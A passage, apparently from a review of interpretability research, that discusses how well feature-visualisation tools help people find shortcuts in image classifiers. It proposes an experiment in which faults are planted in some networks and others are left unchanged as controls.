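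Newer methods such as PCX and SemanticLens are better suited to this problem because they can reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected. But the people who found shortcuts with them had developed the tools themselves and could search for as long as they liked. Nobody knows how many faults they missed, or whether another user would have found the same shortcuts.

There is also little controlled evidence about experts. The border study deliberately used non-experts, and its researchers say that differences in training may have affected the results. Experts have mostly taken part in small usability studies, such as those of ConceptExplainer and SAEfarer. Different kinds of expertise may help with different parts of the task. A dermatologist would know at once that a ruler is not a sign of melanoma, while a machine learning engineer might be quicker to ask whether the network uses its ruler detector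 at all.

In a more realistic experiment, researchers would plant a different fault in each of several networks, leave others unchanged, and tell participants only that something might be wrong. One group could see a catalogue of each network's features, a second could see the features' contributions and heatmaps for single images, and a third could see both. The unchanged networks are essential because a participant who distrusted every model would otherwise get a perfect score.
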